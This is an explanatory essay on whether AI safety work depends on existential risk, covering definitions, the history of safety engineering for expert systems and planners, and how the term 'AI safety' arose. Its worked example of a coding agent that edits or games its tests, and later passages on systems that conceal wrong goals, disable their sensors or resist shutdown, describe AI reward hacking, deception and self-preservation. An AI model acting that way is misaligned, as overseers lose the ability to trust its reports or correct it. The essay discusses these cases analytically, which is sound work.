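# Does AI Safety Work Depend on Existential Risk?

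## What would it mean for AI safety work to need existential risk?

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who work on it study why models fail on unfamiliar inputs, how attackers can manipulate them, how to supervise systems whose work humans cannot easily check, and what rules developers should follow. Recent discussion has linked the field to the danger that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of control over its future. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a growing suggestion that safety work "necessarily entails serious consideration of potential existential threats". After reviewing several hundred mostly peer-reviewed papers, they argue for a wider conception of the field.

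They warn that the suggestion may keep away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to conclude that the field deals only with doomsday scenarios, and make people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures in general. They add that a wider circle of participants could bring in more funding. They still consider existential risk a significant subject for research and policy. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains that a field's boundaries matter because they affect what its members read, whom they work with, which projects get priority and whom governments consult as experts. A funder could therefore turn away useful work on present harms by wrongly accepting the suggestion, or neglect the largest danger by wrongly rejecting it.

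### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defines it as a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a drastic and permanent loss of its potential (quoted in Future of Humanity Institute, 2015). Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition needs both parts. Extinction has to be premature to count, because humanity will die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe. And some outcomes would be about as bad without killing everyone, such as a world dictatorship that never ends, or a war after which advanced civilisation never returns. For AI, the main example is lasting disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

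A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover, even if recovery took many millennia. The two can differ greatly in probability. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000. Writers on AI often use "catastrophic" for both kinds of outcome, so a paper on catastrophic risk need not concern extinction.

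Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social effects of AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that the "alignment" and "ethics" groups overlap and that many researchers fit neither, contrary to a common caricature in which the first group cares only about extinction and the second only about bias. Longtermism is roughly the moral view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority" (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*).

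Safety engineering is much older than these debates. Its practitioners identify the hazards in an engineered system, estimate how likely each one is to cause harm, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The usual definitions come from two international standards bodies, whose guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The guide treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms; ISO/IEC's 1990 edition had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on the current values of society. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, applies the same idea to AI, saying that the harms people accept from a classroom tool differ from those they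 accept in a hospital.

Severity and probability can trade off against each other. A fault with a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person and a fault with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing a million people have the same expected toll, one hundredth of a death. The guide does not require anyone to multiply the two numbers, and a society may tolerate one of these faults and forbid the other. Its definitions set no minimum or maximum severity, so extinction lies at the far end of the same scale as lesser harms. Designers who follow the guide have to identify each hazard, including reasonably foreseeable events, and much of the disagreement is about whether an AI takeover is reasonably foreseeable.

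### Four readings of the claim

The word "necessarily" can carry at least four different claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the rest.

AI safety work might need existential risk by definition, if only work that aims to reduce it counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish what people think they mean by a term from the concept that governs how they apply it in practice, and the second matters more here. The narrow definition therefore gains support if researchers, funders and institutes regularly withhold the label from work on smaller harms. Some researchers do use the term this narrowly. A 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, presents the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or to human control. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks,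 misleading information and labour market risks. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts only 28 papers on catastrophic risk among 2,182 on safety, so a strict definition would also exclude most of the literature. Someone could still stipulate the narrow meaning, and evidence about usage wouldn't refute that. But little would follow from it, because the excluded researchers would keep working to prevent harm under another name.

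AI safety could also depend on existential risk historically, meaning that the field would not exist without that concern. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. Showing that these two came early would not prove the claim, which is about what would have happened without them. A historian would need to show that founders, early funders and the first research agendas cited existential risk, and that nobody else was on the way to the same problems. Engineers who reached those problems independently would be evidence against the claim. The claim may also be true of conferences and grant programmes under the name "AI safety" even if it is false of the technical questions.

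The claim about motive is that people lack sufficient reason to do or fund safety work unless they take existential risk seriously. Surveys of researchers and the stated reasons of funders show what motivates them, and it would count against the claim if many active researchers doubted the risk. Judging whether their reasons are sufficient also requires estimating the lesser harms that the work prevents and comparing them with its cost. The answer probably varies with the project. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to make its product reliable, but it may have none to fund ten years of research on supervising machines that nobody has built.

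Finally, AI safety work might need existential risk for its content, because people who ignore the risk will choose the wrong problems or accept the wrong standards. The ideal test would take two equally able teams, only one of which included existential risk in its hazard analysis, and compare the problems they chose and the results they accepted. In practice, the evidence has to come from individual cases. A dangerous failure that nobody would look for without considering existential risk would support the claim. So would a test that misses such a failure but satisfies everyone who isn't considering existential risk. The claim fails if both teams would end up with the same priorities and tests.

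This last reading is the closest to the phrase "serious consideration", and it does not require believing that catastrophe is likely. Nuclear reactor designers analyse meltdowns they expect never to see. Similarly, a safety researcher could think extinction very unlikely and still include it among the hazards they consider.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher works on a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Developers train the agent by rewarding it when its code passes a set of automatic tests. The agent learns that it can also pass by editing the tests, or by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Shulman and Thornley mention an older case, in which a program paused Tetris forever to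 avoid losing. The researcher puts the tests where the agent cannot alter them and adds some hidden ones, and the agent cheats less. She thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely, and does the work because faulty software hurts the people who rely on it.

If AI safety by definition requires existential risk, her project is not AI safety. Yet a colleague who ran the same experiment out of fear of extinction, and got the same results, would be doing AI safety. A defender of the narrow definition could avoid this oddity by classifying projects by what they contribute rather than by the researcher's motives. But then her project may count as AI safety even though she never considered existential risk.

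The claim by origin does not depend on what she believes. According to *Mind the Gap!*, a 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophers' concerns into five technical problems, including reward hacking. If that history is right, she may have learned her vocabulary from people whose fears she does not share.

She is a counterexample to at least the universal version of the claim about motive, because she has a good reason to do the work and is doing it. But one person's example cannot show that enough others would join her, or that anyone would fund the less profitable parts of the subject.

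The claim by content is harder to settle. Suppose that after her fix the agent cheats on one task in a thousand, and her employer finds this tolerable. Someone concerned about existential risk would want to know whether the agent has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat where the tests cannot detect it. Shulman and Thornley explain that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to perform well in training and conceal that goal until it could act on it. If this possibility ought to change her next experiment, the claim gains some support. But a bank that buys the agent also has reason to fear hidden cheating, and might ask for the same experiment. Establishing the claim would require a case in which the bank would be satisfied with the agent but should not be.

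### Origin and present need

A field can begin for one reason and later stop depending on it. Mathematicians developed probability theory partly to answer questions about gambling, but actuaries today can use it without any interest in dice. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point about AI research, observing that communities with objectionable origins can develop in valuable directions, or the other way round.

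The field's history also can't show that its current work doesn't need existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stress the field's roots in decades of work on robust and reliable systems. Even if they are right about the roots, AI systems have changed, and people who build much more capable ones may need to consider dangers that earlier engineers could ignore. History can still suggest where to look, because the founders' assumptions may survive in the choice of problems or in the standards of success. But they are evidence of a present need only if someone finds them in current work.

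### Existential risk without longtermism

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argues that concern about existential risk doesn't depend on longtermism, though critics and supporters alike often treat it as a longtermist cause. If advanced AI arrives within a few decades and goes wrong, he writes, it may kill "you and everyone you know", which people have reason to prevent even if they don't care about the distant future.

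Shulman and Thornley quantify the argument. They take Ord's estimates for the next century, 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for nuclear war, and combine them as independent risks, which gives 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a population under 9 billion, so they multiply by 5/9. The result is a risk of about 1% that an average American dies this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The inputs are guesses, and they concede that the AI figure is the most speculative. But the calculation doesn't count future generations, so a reader who rejects its conclusion has to dispute the probabilities or the cost of reducing them.

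*x risk mitigation does actually require longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction is the only existential risk that is easy to care about without longtermism. Others, such as irreversible technological regression, count as existential risks because they threaten humanity's long-term potential. The post is right about the concept but overstates how much people need longtermism to care about these risks. A permanent dictatorship would also oppress the people alive when it began, and Greaves expects even those who doubt that extinction is enormously bad to count such a takeover as an existential catastrophe. But how much worse an existential catastrophe is than one that kills billions and leaves survivors to rebuild does depend heavily on future people.

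The difference can affect decisions. Alexander imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equal for someone who counts only present people, while a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander thinks such choices rarely come up in practice. In a reply, the philosopher William MacAskill calls any agreement between the two outlooks fragile, since new evidence or more money could end it.

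Considering only existing people and also counting future generations may already lead to different conclusions about when to develop AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, given how much his earlier work did for longtermism. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. Launching the superintelligence immediately rather than never then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%. When Bostrom also considers delaying the launch, he finds that it is often worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk, though usually for no more than a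 few years. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent could accept the same probabilities and want to wait far longer.

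## What work on safe AI came from engineering?

By the late 1980s, engineers were worrying about the safety of AI systems in hospitals, aircraft and industrial plants. Most of these were expert systems, which apply rules drawn from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing a disease or finding a fault in an engine. If these engineers reached today's AI safety problems independently, that counts against the claim that AI safety work depends on existential risk because of its origins.

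### Expert systems in aircraft and hospitals

NASA commissioned a study of how to assure the quality of AI programs, particularly ones that might advise airline pilots about faults and fuel. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, gave several reasons to distrust such programs. Developers built them by trial and error, often without a written specification, so nobody could say exactly what counted as a failure. Very similar inputs could produce very different outputs, so good results on test cases were a poor guide to how a program would handle the next case. Customers didn't require systematic checking because nobody knew how to do it, and without that requirement nobody learned.

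Rushby proposed separating how well a system should perform from how badly it may perform. One of his examples is a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport planes. It is hard to define the best loading plan, and harder to check that a given plan is the best. But engineers can require that the aircraft stay balanced at every stage of a parachute drop. A second program can check this by calculating the centre of gravity, even if nobody understands how the first program found its plan.

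In medicine, the central figure was John Fox, a psychologist by training who worked at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London. One of his early projects was a program for family doctors that applied a handful of general rules to many thousands of medical facts (Wyatt, *Recollections of John Fox*, 2022). Fox's *Safe expert systems* (1990) reported growing concern about catastrophic errors in medicine and industrial process control, and about catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. He meant accidents on the scale of a hospital or a factory. The nuclear industry was also interested, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* in 1990.

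Fox wanted systems that could cope with unreliable data, recognise when a decision was needed and change their approach as circumstances changed. To make the systems accountable, he wanted investigators to be able to find the reasons for an error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to be able to override the system. The supervisor would therefore need to be able to inspect the goal of a decision and the options, data and assumptions behind it.

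### Safety rules for cancer treatment

A program can work as its designers intended and still give dangerous advice. *Expert systems for safety-critical applications* (Fox, Hammond and colleagues, 1994) called this the problem of "consequential safety". Removing errors from the software and its database, which the paper called intrinsic safety, doesn't solve it, because medical knowledge is incomplete and often uncertain. Fox drew a similar distinction in the title of a 1993 paper, *On the Soundness and Safety of Expert Systems*.

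He and his colleagues worked on the problem in a British government-funded project called RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions). In *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994) reviewed the written plans that doctors follow in trials of cancer treatments. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow, which can lead to fatal infections or bleeding, and patients had died after receiving a drug by the wrong route. From these plans and from talks with clinical staff, the team extracted general safety rules. One rule forbids any action that worsens a hazardous side effect of a necessary treatment if a harmless alternative exists. Under this rule, doctors giving cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys, should avoid certain antibiotics that also damage them. Doctors could change the program's recommendations,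 and it would check their changes against the rules. Since the rules don't mention cancer, the team hoped to reuse them elsewhere.

Simple rules of this kind don't capture the order of events, and errors in that order can be fatal. *Reliable and accountable system design* (Krause, Hesketh and Robertson, 1997) gives a simplified version of a real radiotherapy accident. The machine had a low-power mode, with the beam aimed directly at the patient, and a high-power mode, with a lead shield between the beam and the patient. A rare sequence of commands could switch on high power an instant before the shield was in place, and several patients suffered severe burns, some of them fatal. The software had repeatedly checked the machine's settled states, but the danger arose during the transition between them.

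The RED researchers developed a logic called Lsafe that can express the missing requirement. In words, whenever high power is on from time *t*₁ to time *t*₂, the machine must have finished closing the shield before *t*₁, and the shield must stay closed until *t*₂. Lsafe also has an operator for obligations. If *H* stands for a hazardous state, then

[OBLG]*p* ≡ (¬*p* → *H*),

which means that *p* is obligatory exactly when its absence implies a hazard. In many logics, a program that derived both "*p* must be true" and "*p* is false" would have contradicted itself. In Lsafe it can conclude that something dangerous is happening and go on reasoning about it.

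Fox and Subrata Das brought this work together in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). The book presents PROforma, a logic-based language for building medical software agents, along with methods for managing hazards (Fox, *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, 2001). They chose logic partly because they wanted some guarantee of quality in systems that would affect patients.

Some methods for making AI safe also came from older industries. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recommend starting with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic search for ways that using a system could cause harm. Developers would then place the system in one of four risk categories. The highest covers software that could recommend a harmful drug, and the lowest covers software with no identifiable effect on patients' health. For all but the lowest category, each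 hazard creates a requirement for the design, and testers must show that the design meets it. The developers record their reasoning in a "safety case", a documented argument that they have dealt with the hazards. Fox and Thomson hold that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, rather than zero, so the effort spent on precautions should be proportionate to the danger.

### An agent that avoids doing damage

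In the United States, two researchers at the University of Washington took their starting point from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked what it would take to build this into a working program. They posed four questions:

- How should one formalise the notion of harm?
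- How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
- How should it resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
- When should it prevent a human from harming herself?

"The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. It gave modest examples of harm. A road-repair robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent, or "softbot", frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

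Their agent is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state of the world to a goal. Users can give it two kinds of constraint. The stronger, dont-disturb, protects a condition throughout the plan. Write *W*₀ for the initial state, *W*ⱼ for the state after action *j*, and *C* for the condition. A plan with *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every object that the condition could apply to,

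if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *W*ⱼ for every *j* from 1 to *n*.

The agent therefore has to avoid creating new violations, but it needn't repair old ones. If the condition is that Gore's files are private and one of them is already public, the agent may leave it public. This means dont-disturb constraints never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The weaker constraint, restore, only requires the agent to clean up by the end. A plan satisfies restore(*C*) for a goal *G* if

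*C* is true in *W*₀ implies that *C* is true in *W*ₙ, or that *G* requires *C* to be false.

Under a restore constraint, an agent that has to print a compressed file can decompress it, print it and compress it again. A direct order takes priority over this constraint, so if the only way to do what the user asks leaves a file decompressed, the agent does it anyway. But the agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint.

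Suppose a user tells a softbot to reduce disk use from 95% to below 90%, under a dont-disturb constraint that every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. Deleting paper.tex would free enough space but violate the constraint, because the file has no copy. Weld and Etzioni allow the planner four responses. It can "disavow" the threat if the harmful effect was already true at the start, which doesn't apply here because paper.tex exists. It can "confront" an action that does harm only under some condition by making sure the condition is absent, but deletion always removes the file. It can "evade" the harm by copying the file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise it must "refuse" the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is no tape drive and no other way to free space, disk use stays above 90%.

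Weld and Etzioni's planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the constraints. This takes much less computation than giving the agent a numerical score for every state of the world and asking for the best plan, which in the worst case would require examining every plan. Checking an action against a constraint takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Tidying up is less reliable because the agent adds cleaning actions only after it has found a safe plan, and by then it may have chosen an action whose mess it can't undo.

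Weld and Etzioni admitted that they had raised more questions than they answered. They assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. They made the least progress on protecting people from themselves. An agent with that duty might tidy up while someone was still working, or refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

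Even so, Weld and Etzioni had identified the problem of how to stop an agent from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* took up in 2016. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning also limit what an agent may do in pursuit of reward. Weld and Etzioni came to the problem by thinking about deleted files. Asimov's robots also inspired them, so they didn't draw on engineering alone, but their argument doesn't depend on a threat to humanity.

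### From rules to neural networks

An engineer can read the rules of an expert system, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numbers that mean little to a human reader. Robertson (1997) said in *Guest Editorial* that neural networks needed a different kind of safety argument, based on statistics, with particular attention to inputs unlike the training data. Systems that keep learning after they enter service were harder still. In October 2000, members of a University of York mailing list on safety-critical systems debated how anyone could vouch for a machine that continually changes itself.

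Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, repeated several participants' advice that an engineer should first try to replace the AI component with something else. If the customer won't agree, the engineer should isolate the AI behind conventional safeguards, and if that is impossible, withdraw from the project. Harper also explained that formal methods, which use mathematics to check software, can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specified behaviour is right for the world the machine will operate in.

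Researchers later found ways to prove some facts about neural networks as well. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks choose among advisories such as a weak left turn or a strong right turn. Each unit in these networks outputs the larger of its input and zero, so a solver can treat it as two simple cases. Each network has 300 units, which gives too many combinations to check one by one, so the solver splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. The researchers proved that several properties held for all inputs within a stated range, and for other properties they found inputs on which a network failed. But Harper's point still applies, because someone has to decide which properties make an aircraft safe.

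In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney gave machine learning a more general account of safety, defining it as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. Risk here is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce, such as uncertainty about how a model will behave on unfamiliar cases. Varshney also counted an outcome as a harm only if it was severe enough, whereas the ISO/IEC guide sets no minimum severity.

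His definition explains why good average performance can be misleading. Developers usually choose a model *h* that minimises the average loss on *m* training examples,

(1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *L* measures how bad the prediction *h*(*x*ᵢ) is when the correct answer is *y*ᵢ. Suppose 10 patients out of 10,000 have a rare condition and the model misdiagnoses all of them but nobody else. Its error rate is only 0.1%. The average also reveals little about a hospital whose patients differ from those in the data. Varshney therefore turned to four strategies from older branches of engineering. Developers can choose models that people can interpret, leave a margin for error, let the model pass difficult cases to a human, and design procedures that help users avoid mistakes.

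DNV (2018), a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, called the safe use of AI a top priority. Safety cases became routine in some hospitals. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* notes that two mandatory British standards require a safety case for health IT systems in clinical use.

The tradition's basic methods have changed little. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes two main approaches to AI in safety-critical settings. In one, developers identify the properties that a model needs, such as robustness and interpretability, and build a safety case around them. In the other, they start with a classical hazard analysis, often a form of HAZOP, and derive the requirements from it. Fox and Thomson had recommended both safety cases and hazard analysis in 2003.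 The newer work adds that a safe model isn't enough, because much also depends on how clinicians use its advice. Rushby had earlier mentioned folklore that users either rely completely on such programs or ignore them.

### What the engineers did not consider

Fox later discussed these limits with Muehlhauser, who came from the other tradition, in *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of superintelligence. Muehlhauser asked whether people could make a machine with general intelligence safe. Fox said that standard safety engineering was probably adequate for simple household robots and for the "nursebots" then on trial in hospitals. Existing techniques would also help with specialised systems in situations their designers could anticipate. But people would expect a general intelligence to deal with hazards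 its designers could not foresee, and he saw no convincing reason to think that current methods could guarantee the safety of even a clinical superintelligence.

The earlier work supports his view. Hammond and colleagues could write a rule about kidney damage because oncologists already knew which drugs caused it. Rushby's loading program could be much better at finding plans than its users, who still knew what would make a plane crash. If a system's plans are too complicated for anyone to predict their effects, nobody can write the equivalent of the centre-of-gravity check. HAZOP has a similar weakness, because the analysts have to be able to imagine the hazard.

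The engineers also assumed that a system would not work against its safeguards. Fox asked for a supervisor that could override an expert system, but had no reason to ask whether the system might try to prevent it. In Weld and Etzioni's planner, the safety check is part of the search for a plan, and the agent has no other goal that would be easier to achieve without the check. Under Asimov's Third Law, a robot must protect its own existence, subject to the other two laws. Weld and Etzioni quote this law but don't give their agent that goal. Modern developers can't assume that a system will cooperate with its safeguards, because they train systems whose goals they can't simply read in the code.

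These omissions were reasonable at the time, since nobody writing about chemotherapy software in 1994 needed a theory of machine deception, but they limit what the history can prove. By 2000, engineers had independently identified the problems of side effects, unfamiliar inputs, human override and software that follows a bad specification. Their arguments did not rest on a threat to humanity, so the claim by origin fails for those four problems. But in the work described here, the engineers did not independently identify the problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisors and may have different goals. Fox discussed a superintelligence when MIRI asked him about the distant future, and he said that his field had much to learn from researchers who worried about one.

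Ordinary harms were reason enough for Fox to spend decades on safety work and for the British government to fund RED, but software companies were less interested. Fox told Muehlhauser that he had naively assumed AI developers would accept a duty of care, as drug companies do. The companies that built products on AI research concentrated on winning customers, and "safety always takes a back seat". Customers bought the products anyway, which counts against Weld and Etzioni's prediction, though this is one researcher's account of medical software and may not hold for the whole industry. Fox concluded that AI would probably need regulation like that of the pharmaceutical industry, where companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it.

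## How did "AI safety" become the name for work on existential risk?

While Fox was writing safety rules for hospital software, a few mathematicians, novelists and philosophers were asking whether people could stay in control of machines smarter than themselves. The two lines of work were largely separate until 2015, when people from both signed the same open letter. Around that time, "AI safety" became the usual name for a field that included both, and people have disagreed about the term's meaning ever since.

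### Machines beyond human control

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", though he didn't explain how it would happen. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he had admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he defended conjecture because it can suggest useful research. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) consider most writing on the subject before 2000 extremely speculative.

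Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, added in a 1960 essay that control might fail because machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (quoted in Wang, 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). A fast machine may also act before anyone can intervene. Wiener therefore advised people to make sure beforehand that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added an argument about speed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it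 under control". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge took up the argument in 1993 and named the physical extinction of the human race as the worst outcome. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", but later helped to found a research centre on existential risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the worry into a research programme, although he first wanted to build the machine. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff first hoped to speed up the arrival of advanced AI and turned to the risks in 2005, though Burden and colleagues find the date of the change unclear. Yudkowsky asked what goals a self-improving system should have and how it could keep them. One of his answers was that it should do what humanity would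 want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes would then agree. He called the desired result "Friendly AI". The institute later became MIRI, whose interviewer asked Fox about superintelligence.

Nick Bostrom connected this programme to a general theory of disaster. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he put a badly programmed superintelligence in the same category as nuclear war, and he later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He also argued that we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence, since almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He developed a suggestion by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence with the goal of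 making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

The engineers had not considered this possibility, that a system could have a reason to defeat its own safeguards. Bostrom collected the arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised. The group now had wide publicity, but Campos and Schiff report a common criticism that only a minority of people at Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes had a background in technical AI research.

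### The letter and the grants of 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought mainstream AI researchers into the discussion. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and experts in law, economics and risk. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), provided part of the funding (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

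The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which more than 8,000 people signed. The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and to ensure that they do what people want. The text of the letter contains neither "safety" nor "extinction". Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed it, but so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Other signers included Weld and Etzioni, who had designed an agent to avoid deleting its user's files.

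Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's longer paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), sets out the kind of research the signatories wanted. Much of it concerns unemployment, the liability of car makers, privacy and autonomous weapons. The technical parts use the same four headings twice, first for the near future and then for very capable systems.

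| Heading | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a self-driving car's software does | Proving it for a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity: is the specification right? | A robot vacuum that dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again | A system that takes control of its own reward signal |
| Security: can anyone manipulate it? | Defending AI systems against intruders | Building containers for systems that might attack from within |
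| Control: can people correct it? | Handing a car back to its human driver | Designing systems that don't resist shutdown |

Russell and colleagues quoted Weld and Etzioni's prediction that society would reject unsafe agents, and also cited Good, Bostrom and MIRI. They argued that even if the probability of superintelligence is only non-negligible, a modest amount of research is justified for the same reason as home insurance. They also quoted a 2008–09 panel of AI scientists whose members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion but thought more research on the subject would be valuable.

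Musk had a more definite motive for funding the research. He gave FLI $10 million, and *Request for proposals for Musk/FLI AI research grants* attributed the gift partly to Bostrom's book and to AI's links with existential risk. In the announcement, published in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk said of the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The phrase "AI safety" was Musk's, not the researchers'. Tegmark wanted to avoid talk of killer robots and said, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

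Nearly 300 applicants competed for about $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that treated AI as part of its programme on global catastrophic risks, added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more of them. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the 37 successful projects, which included one at MIRI on superintelligent systems and others on how AI could explain its decisions, its economic effects and human control of weapons. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a related grant of £1 million to the two existential-risk centres at Oxford and Cambridge. So donors who worried about catastrophe paid for much research that people could value for other reasons.

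Open Philanthropy described all this as the "nascent field of AI safety research" and said that these were the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on the subject. The British government had funded RED two decades earlier, which is hard to reconcile with that claim unless "AI safety" already meant something narrower than making AI safe. The funders and applicants also had close ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, a charity evaluator then closely linked to Open Philanthropy, and that five applicants had worked for or with Bostrom's institute.

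### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

One of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy to review the applications was Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The next year he was a lead author of the paper that did most to set the field's technical agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its subject is accidents, in which designers have a task in mind but the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates five problems:

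- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it disables its own vision so that it won't find any mess.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- Safe exploration: it tries out different ways to mop, and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
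- Distributional shift: it takes habits that worked in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

In the first two cases the designers have chosen the wrong objective. In the third they have the right one, but checking it is too much work to do often. The last two arise from the way the robot learns, even if its objective is correct.

None of the five problems requires a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as Bostrom's, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They didn't call the scenarios impossible, and they expected all five problems to become more important as AI became more capable. They took the name "AI safety" from public discussions, which often used it for the reduction of accident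 risk.

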